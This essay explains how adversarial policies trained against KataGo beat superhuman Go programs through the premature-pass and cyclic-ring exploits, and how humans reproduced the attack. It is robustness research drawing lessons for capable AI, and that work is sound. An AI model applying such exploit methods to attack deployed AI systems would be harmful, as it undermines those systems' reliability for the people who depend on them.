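# What exploits of superhuman game AIs imply for the robustness of capable AI

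## How Go programs work and what it means to exploit one

Computer programs play the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat one of the strongest of these programs in almost every game, even though a human novice can beat those opponents.

Researchers call an opponent of this sort an adversarial policy. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, for every situation. An adversarial policy wins by making one particular opponent, the victim, fail rather than by playing well in general. It does this with an exploit, which is a repeatable way of making a system fail badly by steering it into situations it misjudges. What such exploits imply for capable AI outside Go depends a good deal on how Go programs choose their moves and on what the attackers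 could do.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. The empty points directly beside a stone, horizontally or vertically, are its liberties. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes the whole string from the board. The British Go Association's *How to Play* uses "group" for several strings of one colour lying close together.

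Most rule sets forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. (Where the rules allow it, the stone is removed immediately.) This is why "eyes", the empty spaces inside a group, decide whether the group survives. If a group has only a single one-point eye, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent would need to fill both, but the first stone played into either would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the group lives permanently. If living enemy stones surround a group and it cannot make two eyes, it is dead even while it still has liberties, and human players usually leave it on the board rather than capture it.

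A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Humans then agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers need a more mechanical rule, and *The game of Go* (Tromp and Taylor, 2014) provides one. A player's score is the number of points that the player's stones occupy, plus the number of empty points from which a path along other empty points leads only to that player's stones. The basic rule does not remove dead stones, so a white stone that could not escape capture but is still in Black's territory when both sides pass counts for White. It also prevents the empty points around it from counting for Black. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which removes enemy stones only from inside groups that no sequence of enemy moves could capture. They also gave White 6.5 points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. The half point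 prevents ties.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

The strongest Go programs follow a method from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Japanese chess and Go from their rules alone. Its neural network takes in a board position and has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head estimates, as a single number, how the game will end from that position.

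The network can play without search by picking a move that the policy head rates highly. To play better, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and includes the new value in the running average of every position along the path.

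What remains is the choice of move at each point of the walk. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked. The walk takes the move c with the highest score, where

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the probability the policy head assigns to c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and N is the total number of playouts for all the moves available at that point. The first part of the sum is larger for moves that have turned out well so far, and the second is larger for moves with a high policy probability and few playouts.

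Suppose the search has run 100 playouts, 79 through move A and 21 through move B. The policy head gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1, but the positions after A have averaged 0.55 and those after B 0.60. A then scores about 0.63 and B 0.65, so the next playout goes through B. Search can therefore override the policy head's initial ranking. But a move C that has a probability of 0.001 and has never been tried gets a bonus of only 0.011. KataGo fills in its missing average with a figure somewhat below the value of the current position, so C scores about 0.40 and may not get a playout for a very long time. The policy head mostly determines which moves the search explores, and the values the search averages come from the same network, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game.

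A program's search budget is usually measured in visits, the steps of look-ahead search it makes before each move. When the budget runs out, the program picks a move according to how many playouts went through each. With only one visit, the program does no search and takes its move directly from the policy head.

Both heads learn through self-play, training in which the program improves by playing against copies of itself. It starts from random play. For every position in a game the program records the probabilities s(a) that the search settled on for each move a, and at the end it records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

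loss = (z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v and p(a) are the outputs of the value head and the policy head. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second pulls the policy head towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third merely keeps the network's parameters θ small. Since search usually finds better moves than the raw policy head, imitating the search improves the policy head, and a better policy head makes the next round of search better still. AlphaZero needed eight hours of this to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five.

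The positions in the training data come from the program's own play. Designers add some variety. KataGo, for instance, mixes random noise into the policy head's probabilities at the start of each training search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search can try unexpected moves. In the main run that Wu describes, a new network also had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the old network before it could replace it. This procedure does not include opponents with a very different style.

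### KataGo

David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019, and Go players, including professionals, practise against it and use it to analyse their games. Its main training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and generated about 4.2 million games of self-play. It used about 1.4 processor-years, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero. KataGo needed less computation partly because its network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Errors in the ownership predictions show which region the network misjudged, which is hard to tell from a win or loss alone. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo uses these predictions only to learn faster, not to choose its moves.

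Volunteers have since continued the training on their own machines, in a public run that the KataGo project organises through its website. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the network they attacked would have taken at least 15,881 days, or more than 43 years, on a single V100 processor.

They also estimated KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The best human player was rated 3,845 when they wrote. They put the KataGo network at about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional. With eight playouts per move it ranked among the top 500 players in the world, with more than 128 it was superhuman, and with 512 it reached about 4,500. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) puts the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a later and stronger network.

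Wang and colleagues estimated these ratings indirectly, without matches between KataGo and champions. They started from ELF OpenGo's record of 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals, then used a chain of matches between programs to rate KataGo. This method assumes that if one player is stronger than a second, and the second is stronger than a third, the first will beat the third. They state this openly, and the ranks of no-search KataGo bots on a public Go server give some independent support for the lower ratings. The assumption is probably sound for ordinary opponents, but it fails for adversarial policies.

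### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory offers an exact way of saying how badly a player can fail. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, one in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Write u(π, π′) for the average payoff to a player who follows policy π against an opponent who follows π′. The minimax value of the game is the most that the player can guarantee against every possible opponent:

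g = max over π of [ min over π′ of u(π, π′) ]

A best response to π is the opposing policy that makes u(π, π′) as small as possible, in other words the opponent that π would least like to meet. Exploitability is the distance between the guarantee and that worst result:

exploitability(π) = g − min over π′ of u(π, π′)

The exploitability of a policy π is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against π than it could win against perfect play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and averages the figure over both colors, because the game differs slightly for Black and White.

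In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Choosing each move a third of the time guarantees an average of 0, and no policy guarantees more, so g = 0. An agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. If an agent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, constant paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Constant rock breaks even and constant scissors loses 0.25 a round, so paper is the best response and the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

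The best response is easy to find when there are only three moves to compare, but in a large game the exact calculation has to go through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for one form of two-player poker with roughly 10^14 decision points, and Go has around 10^170. Researchers can instead train an opponent and see how much it wins. By definition, no opponent wins more than the best response does, so the winnings of any adversarial policy are a lower bound on exploitability, which may be much larger. Suppose someone attacks the half-rock agent with a mixture of half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors. The attack gains only 0.0625 a round, a quarter of what the best response would gain. A failed attack proves very little, since someone who tried only scissors would lose steadily and might conclude that the agent was safe.

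The gap can also be large in practice. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The learned attack achieved all of the possible exploitation against a player that folds every hand, but only 69 percent against one that calls every bet, even though any beginner would learn to exploit that player.

A second poker result in the same paper helps show why weaknesses can stay hidden. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, a nearly perfect player won 0.72 units a game from a program that had learned by a standard method. A best response to that program would have won about 2.4. A player who plays soundly doesn't target an opponent's particular faults, so a program can face strong opponents for years without anyone discovering how badly it could lose. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and Wang and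 colleagues know of nobody who had used their exploits before them.

In a game like Go, where the payoff is simply a win or a loss, exploitability does not measure how hard a program is to beat. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one especially clever line of play has the same maximum exploitability as a program that always resigns. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so a winning line almost certainly exists against any current program, and how hard that line is to find is more informative than whether it exists. There were reasons to expect that finding one would be very hard. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable policy, and a program that trains against itself for millions of games ought to find and fix its easily exploited weaknesses.

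### The attacker's position

The program used to attack KataGo could place a stone or pass, like any other player, but it could not alter the position, the rules or the victim's input. The attackers had what security researchers call gray-box access. They could feed any position into a copy of the victim's network and read its outputs, but they could not inspect the weights, the numbers that determine those outputs. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access, and anyone can run a copy of open-source software. With this access, an attacker planning several moves ahead can use the network's policy head to predict the victim's replies, exactly if the victim plays without search and approximately if it searches.

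The victim's policy also stayed fixed. Like a program that a company has finished training and released, it did not learn from its defeats. This helps the attacker because a player with a fixed policy is effectively part of the environment, like the layout of a maze, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem. The attacker can then use ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, to search for a best response.

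Beating the victim is not enough to count as an exploit, because someone could run KataGo's own training method for longer and produce a program that wins by being better at Go. Wang and colleagues guard against this partly by tracking how much computation their attack uses, but their main test is non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. This pattern is odd among Go players, because general skill should carry over from one opponent to the next. If the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, then skill at Go cannot explain the adversary's wins, and they must depend on something peculiar to KataGo.

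To complete the triangle, one of the paper's co-authors, a novice at Go, played the adversaries by hand and won. The narrowest win, against the stronger adversary, was by 36.5 points. The team also put that adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, novice level. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary planned its moves as though its human opponents would reply like KataGo, so its forecasts were wrong. Wang and colleagues doubt that better forecasts would have helped much, since their adversaries transferred poorly even between different versions of KataGo. This seems a reasonable inference, though they did not test it. The triangle is, if anything, a demanding standard, because it would miss a trick against KataGo if the player using it was also strong enough to beat the amateur.

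The idea of an adversarial policy is older than the work on Go. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against fixed victims in contests between simulated robots. The opponents received less than 3 percent as much training as the victims. In one contest, the opponent stopped a runner from reaching the finish line in 86 percent of attempts without ever standing up. But the victims performed below human level, so they may have fallen over because they had not yet learned to run well. Some theorists had also argued that real games become more transitive as players improve, in which case weaknesses of this kind should fade with skill. A proper test required a victim well beyond human ability.

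## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They changed KataGo's training method so that the resulting program would learn to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

### Training an adversary

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than copies of itself, and it learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. Most of KataGo's moves are excellent, so a network that also trained on them would have learned partly to play like KataGo.

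The look-ahead search had to change too. An ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this would plan against an opponent as weak as itself. So when its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, the adversary runs KataGo's network on that position and samples a reply from the policy head's probabilities. On its own turns, it chooses moves by the usual scoring rule. The averages that guide the search exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game is over, because the adversary's network never trains on them.

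Suppose the adversary threatens a large group that any competent player would defend at once. An ordinary search predicts that defense and rates the threat as a wasted move. But if KataGo's policy head gives a 95 percent probability to a move elsewhere, the modified search calculates that the threat works about nineteen times in twenty.

This search assumes KataGo plays without look-ahead, even when KataGo uses plenty of it. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. That multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used it only in limited experiments.

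The adversary's network was small, needing about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic as KataGo's to evaluate a position. It started from random weights because the attackers had ruled out access to KataGo's weights, and because they thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than become another strong player. But a program that moves at random loses every game to KataGo, so it can't learn from the results which of its moves were better. KataGo's training method helps a little because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point, and these predictions can improve even in lost games.

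A curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents, helped the adversary most. The KataGo project publishes snapshots of its network from throughout training, so the adversary could start against an old, weak one and move to the next when it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, it worked through 11 snapshots that played without search. It then faced the strongest network with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. In these later stages, it had to win 75 percent of its games before moving on.

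### The premature pass

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that played without search, and it learned a strategy that looks absurd to a Go player. It secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo take almost everything else. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area that would be unlikely to survive if play continued. KataGo, far ahead by ordinary reckoning, passes while those stones are still on the board. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

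Under the computer rules, the stray stones then count because KataGo has not yet made the groups around them completely safe from capture. These stones prevent KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full, so the adversary wins.

The attacking program won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 processor, 0.13 percent of the computation used to train that network.

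Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After KataGo's last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by about 86. A neural network can judge such positions correctly, since the adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, close to the true figure of 98.8 percent.

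Even a program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. Those wins depended mostly on White's komi, though, while the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

Still, this exploit did not beat a superhuman player, because KataGo without search plays at the level of a weak professional. The exploit stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move. Some Go players also objected that people would have scored these games as wins for KataGo, but the matches used the computer rules that KataGo had trained under.

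At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker also used the victim's policy in its search. Wang and colleagues cite win rates for the attacker of 90 percent when the replica did not search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. These wins also came from the scoring at the end of the game. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that human players would have removed the dead stones and declared AlphaZero the winner. The attack did much less well in chess.

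This victim's strength is hard to judge because DeepMind never released it and it has no record against people. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating indirectly, as they did for KataGo. Their estimates for the replica with 800 visits ranged from roughly the 300th best player in the world to slightly better than Lee Sedol, depending on where they started.

Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) give a plain-language account of the KataGo work in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. They argue that two teams finding different exploits in different programs is strong evidence that AlphaZero's method is inherently vulnerable. That claim seems too strong if it rests on the AlphaZero result, which depends on a scoring convention and on a victim that may not have been superhuman. The events after Wang and colleagues blocked the pass exploit are better evidence.

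### The cyclic attack

A rule added to KataGo's code blocked the pass adversary's attack. The patched program may pass only when every legal move lies inside its own completely secure territory. The patch hardly affected its ordinary strength, since it won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version when both played without search. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

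The patch introduced a small weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo often cannot pass, so it plays and loses stones. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, but it lost to the unpatched one. A new exploit therefore counted as a discovery about KataGo only if it also worked against the unpatched version.

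Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary that met this condition. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin at that setting, and the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo had far larger search budgets.

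Training this second adversary took much more computation than training the first, about 14 percent of the amount used for KataGo. It played less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had, but the games took a lot of computation because, late in the curriculum, KataGo was searching so much before every move. An earlier snapshot of the adversary, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, already won 94 percent of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

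The adversary uses a method now known as the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. An expert player on the team analysed one such game move by move, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White plays poorly from the beginning, and before move 10 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90 percent. A strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage. At move 20 White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that is dead by any normal judgment. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. The expert suspected that this helps White later, because Black is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer moves there.

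Black's stones around the small group gradually link into a loop. From move 74, White uses its "dead" stones as the inner half of a trap, and over more than a hundred moves it also closes in on the loop from outside. Until White plays move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could save the loop with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. The expert thought even someone who had been playing for only a few months might find that move, but KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 closes the trap, and Black cannot recover in the remaining 109 moves.

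KataGo's forecasts give almost no warning of the capture. It typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, and the prediction collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before. In some games the forecast swings wildly before it settles on a loss. The adversary's forecasts are less confident and change much more slowly. David Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have difficulty evaluating the status of groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare.

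The adversary began making rings only partway through its training run of 545 million steps. At about 220 million steps, it was beating a version of KataGo that did not search by luring it into forming one big group with few liberties and leaving many single stones around the group for KataGo to capture. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary would then capture the whole group. By about 270 million steps the adversary was mostly making rings, but it did not consistently beat KataGo with search until almost the end of the run.

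The earlier trick worked less well against a very early KataGo snapshot, even though it was a much weaker player. The expert attributed this to the many unnecessary defensive moves the snapshot made when ahead, some of which happened to save the big group. Human beginners often do the same, because they can't tell when a defence is needed.

The expert also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost and found that it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it, in some cases because the adversary's search wrongly modelled KataGo as not looking ahead. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but often with moves that a player who is far ahead would make anyway to wrap up the game. KataGo may therefore have won some of these games without detecting the danger.

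The adversary plays Go very badly outside this one plan, which is why the team's novice, Tony Wang, could beat it. *Human games*, the team's page of game records, also lists Wang's two games against the pass adversary, which he won by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack was specific to one network by playing the cyclic adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary was at a serious disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which were often not the moves its new opponents made. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These win rates are low, but the adversary loses to novices, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

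People can also use the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without help from a computer. On KGS, a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and then the strongest program available there. In the one loss, Pelrine still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

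In Pelrine's version, the human first places a small group as bait and lets the program surround it. The human then surrounds the program's ring and secures the capture before the program defends, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the bait in place by move 36. By move 95, completing the ring was the best move for KataGo, which was playing Black. Its mistake was leaving the ring undefended afterward. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

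These games show that the attack works without access to the victim's network or exact predictions of its replies. A person can learn the idea from game records and apply it to a program they have never studied. It is less clear how strong a player that person has to be, since Pelrine is far stronger than the adversary. Others have since done the same, and Wang and colleagues list human wins against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

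Pelrine even won a game in which JBXKata005 began with a head start of nine stones on the board. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that head start would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. Pelrine played only one game at nine stones, but also won when giving the program three stones and five.

A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how large that handicap is. KataGo gave Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, a two-stone head start in each of three games. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 valued the two stones at about 17 points and reported that KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two. People in the Go world had mostly expected Shin to lose the match, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*,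 2026). The top-ranked player, playing normal Go, did better than expected by winning with two extra stones, while an amateur using the cyclic attack had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it nine.

Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, has also described the weakness. In an August 2026 livestream, he said people can now beat the best programs by playing dumb, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on 凤凰网. Ke said researchers first set a very weak AI against a strong one and then found that people could do the same. The human plays messy, confusing moves, and the program follows along passively until it is worn down, even with a nine-stone start. Ke called this a bug rather than a win by real strength, and was sure he could have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known about it.

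This is one player's account, not an experiment. The history and the nine stones closely match the work on KataGo, so Ke was probably describing the cyclic attack. But messy play alone wouldn't be enough, because Pelrine's games required a deliberate encirclement. The post includes no game records or win rates. It also doesn't name the current programs the method beats, which matters because KataGo's developers have been training it on cyclic positions since December 2022. The claim about AlphaGo is a guess, though a reasonable one given how many similar programs have lost this way.

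## Strength on average and strength in the worst case

KataGo can play very well in ordinary games and still lose to the cyclic adversary because average-case and worst-case performance are different measures of playing strength. Average-case performance is how well a player does against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case performance, or robustness, is how well it does against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat.

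Write W(π, π′) for the probability that policy π beats policy π′ when each takes Black half the time, and D(π′) for the share of π's games that it plays against π′. Then

average case: A(π) = Σ D(π′) × W(π, π′), summed over all opponents π′

worst case: R(π) = min over π′ of W(π, π′)

Ratings and tournament results measure the average win rate A against a particular mix of opponents D. The worst-case win rate R can be converted to exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, exploitability in Go equals 1 − 2R, because a perfect player can always win with one of the two colours, so it wins at least half its games when it plays both equally often.

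A minimum can't exceed an average, so A is always at least as high as R. In the other direction there is almost no guarantee. Suppose a player wins 99 percent of its games, and one particular opponent makes up a tenth of them. Even if every loss came against that opponent, the player would still beat it 90 percent of the time. For an opponent with share w, the general bound is

W ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/w

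When the share falls to 1 percent, the bound falls to zero, so it rules out nothing for opponents that rare or rarer. These include opponents that nobody has built yet, whose share is zero.

### What a rare flaw costs

A flaw that arises in 1 game in 1,000 barely changes a player's win rate, even if the player loses every game in which it arises. Against an otherwise equal opponent, the player still wins half of the other 999 games, so its win rate is 49.95 percent instead of 50.

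The Elo system converts win rates into differences between ratings. A player who wins a share W of games against an opponent should have a rating that is higher by

d = 400 × log₁₀(W / (1 − W))

For W = 0.4995, this gives −0.35, or about a third of an Elo point. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits was about 650 Elo points above the best human.

No practical test would detect a difference of a third of an Elo point. In n games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n, so a deficit of 0.05 percentage points reaches two standard errors only after four million games, about as many as KataGo played in its whole main training run. The flaw would usually not appear at all in the 200-game test that decided whether a new network replaced the old one.

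The value head gets a somewhat stronger signal because it learns from individual positions. If it predicts a certain win and the game ends in a loss, the squared error is 4. But making that mistake on half the moves of one game in a thousand adds only 0.002 to the average loss, while a perfectly balanced position has a squared error of 1 even with the best possible prediction. This also assumes that the opponent exploits the mistake, and in self-play the opponent is a copy with the same weakness. If neither copy detects that a group is in danger, the group may well survive, and the training data then record a win for the side that misjudged it.

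The frequency in this example is realistic. In an online discussion of the attack, Wu estimated that large rings of the vulnerable kind probably occur in less than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. After the KataGo project set a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to start from positions with such rings, the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months. Wu took this as further evidence that the natural frequency had been much lower.

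An opponent who knows about the flaw can raise that frequency. The table shows how much the same flaw worsens results against an otherwise equal opponent.

| Share of games in which the flaw arises | Flawed player's win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.95% | −0.35 |
| 1% | 49.5% | −3.5 |
| 10% | 45% | −35 |
| 50% | 25% | −191 |
| 97% | 1.5% | −727 |

A weaker opponent can still win most of its games if it can reliably bring about a flaw that decides the game, even if it loses all the others. The cyclic adversary won roughly 97 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

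An Elo rating is a single number, so it can't describe an opponent like this. By the Elo formula, the adversary's win rate puts it more than 600 points above a program that was far above any human, yet its games against people put it at novice level. Even its 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo is too good for a novice. In the discussion where Wu gave the estimate for rings, Tony Wang calculated that the same win rate against the world's top human player would give a player a rating of about 3,245, which is among the 250 best.

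### Whether KataGo is superhuman

That discussion took place under a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author originally claimed in the title that Go had been "un-solved", then changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs. The author argued that people win games by knowing things their opponents don't, and that it doesn't matter where the knowledge came from. If someone beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with a line found by a computer, Carlsen would still have lost to that person.

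One commenter thought this misdescribed the result. Theorists call a game solved when they know how it ends under perfect play, and nobody had solved Go in that sense. More importantly, the humans who beat KataGo used a strategy found through a training run much like KataGo's own, with a substantial computing budget. The commenter doubted that querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times until a losing line turned up would count as beating Carlsen. The post's author replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so what a person learns from the computer has to be compressed into something they can apply to new positions, which chess players would call a tactic or a strategy.

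This reply is hard to fault in Pelrine's case, because Pelrine also used the idea against Leela Zero, a program that the adversary had never trained against. But it doesn't settle whether KataGo is superhuman, because the word has several meanings. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was superhuman by a wide margin if the word means beating the best people when they play their normal game, but not if it means that no person can win, however well prepared. That version also didn't play better than people in every position, since even a near-beginner might have saved some of the rings it lost.

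Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, has used the phrase "typically superhuman". David Wu has described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst case. Wu's wording is more useful because it also identifies worst-case performance as the weakness.

None of these meanings requires near-perfect play, which people are poor at recognising. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) cites a study of the board game Awari that checked programs against a database of perfect play. Two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

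### Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start and far more thinking time than the program had. He had five hours for each game, followed by overtime of 30 seconds a move. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the organisers chose these conditions to give both sides a roughly equal chance. The result is therefore little evidence that KataGo is weaker than its reputation.

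信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99 percent chance of winning. If that figure came from a Go program, as such figures usually do, it assumes that both sides will play like the program. It was a poor guide to a human's chances, since Shin had the same two-stone handicap in the first game and resigned after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and, according to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

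Shin does not seem to have used an exploit. In the second game, 羊城晚报 reported, Shin chose a long set opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which settles much of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. Tony Wang, in the discussion with Wu, listed this opening among the older known weaknesses of Go programs, but added that targeted countermeasures had since stopped people from winning consistently with it. Shin chose it to protect the lead, and the game stayed difficult. At one point Shin expected to lose. The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle, according to 信報, and was mostly a contest over territory. Neither account mentions a captured ring.

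Shin did take account of how programs behave. The Live in the Future blog post *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes Shin as saying that a program does not take unlikely gambits even when it is behind. A player who is ahead can benefit from that by playing quietly. But keeping a lead against KataGo takes exceptionally good Go, and no amateur beats Shin. Shin's win therefore lacks the circular pattern that identifies an adversarial policy, in which the policy beats the program, the program beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the policy.

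The series therefore bears on average-case strength, and three games are weak evidence even about that. If each game had been a coin toss, Shin would have won the series half the time. Live in the Future estimates the gap in skill by subtracting Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap, and gets more than 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. It attributes the narrowing to Shin's change of style, but acknowledges that three games are far too few to establish this. It also quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

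羊城晚报 observes that when a program starts a fight or ignores a group that isn't yet safe, its human opponent feels almost certain that the program has an answer ready, so strong players try to avoid fighting. This is usually sensible, but a player who trusts KataGo's judgement will also think that a ring it has left undefended by mistake needs no defence. A program's average strength can therefore discourage people from testing its weak points.

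### What follows from the Go result

The general lesson that people draw from these games rests on an argument with three premises:

Premise 1: With enough search, KataGo was far better at Go than any human in ordinary play.

Premise 2: Researchers found, at modest cost, an opponent that beat it almost every time.

Premise 3: That opponent did not win by being better at Go.

Conclusion: High competence is not sufficient for robustness.

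The premise about KataGo's competence relied at first on indirect ratings. Shin's series against a later version of the program gives it some direct support, because the world's top player needed a two-stone handicap and extra time to be competitive. The amateur's wins over the adversary show that the adversary was not better at Go than KataGo.

"Modest cost" is the most debatable part. The attack used 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, or about 2,200 days on a single V100 processor, which is more than a hobbyist would normally use. If it had needed several times KataGo's own computation, the result would have been much less worrying. Using the exploit also took far fewer resources than finding it, and almost none once Pelrine had learned the method from game records.

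The conclusion is only that a system can be very strong on average and have almost no strength in the worst case. One clear example from a single game, Go, is enough to establish this. Competence alone therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe from exploitation.

Gains in competence can also bring some robustness. In Go, a modest amount of search made the program stronger and was enough to stop the premature-pass exploit. The Go results therefore show, at most, that gains in competence leave some weaknesses open.

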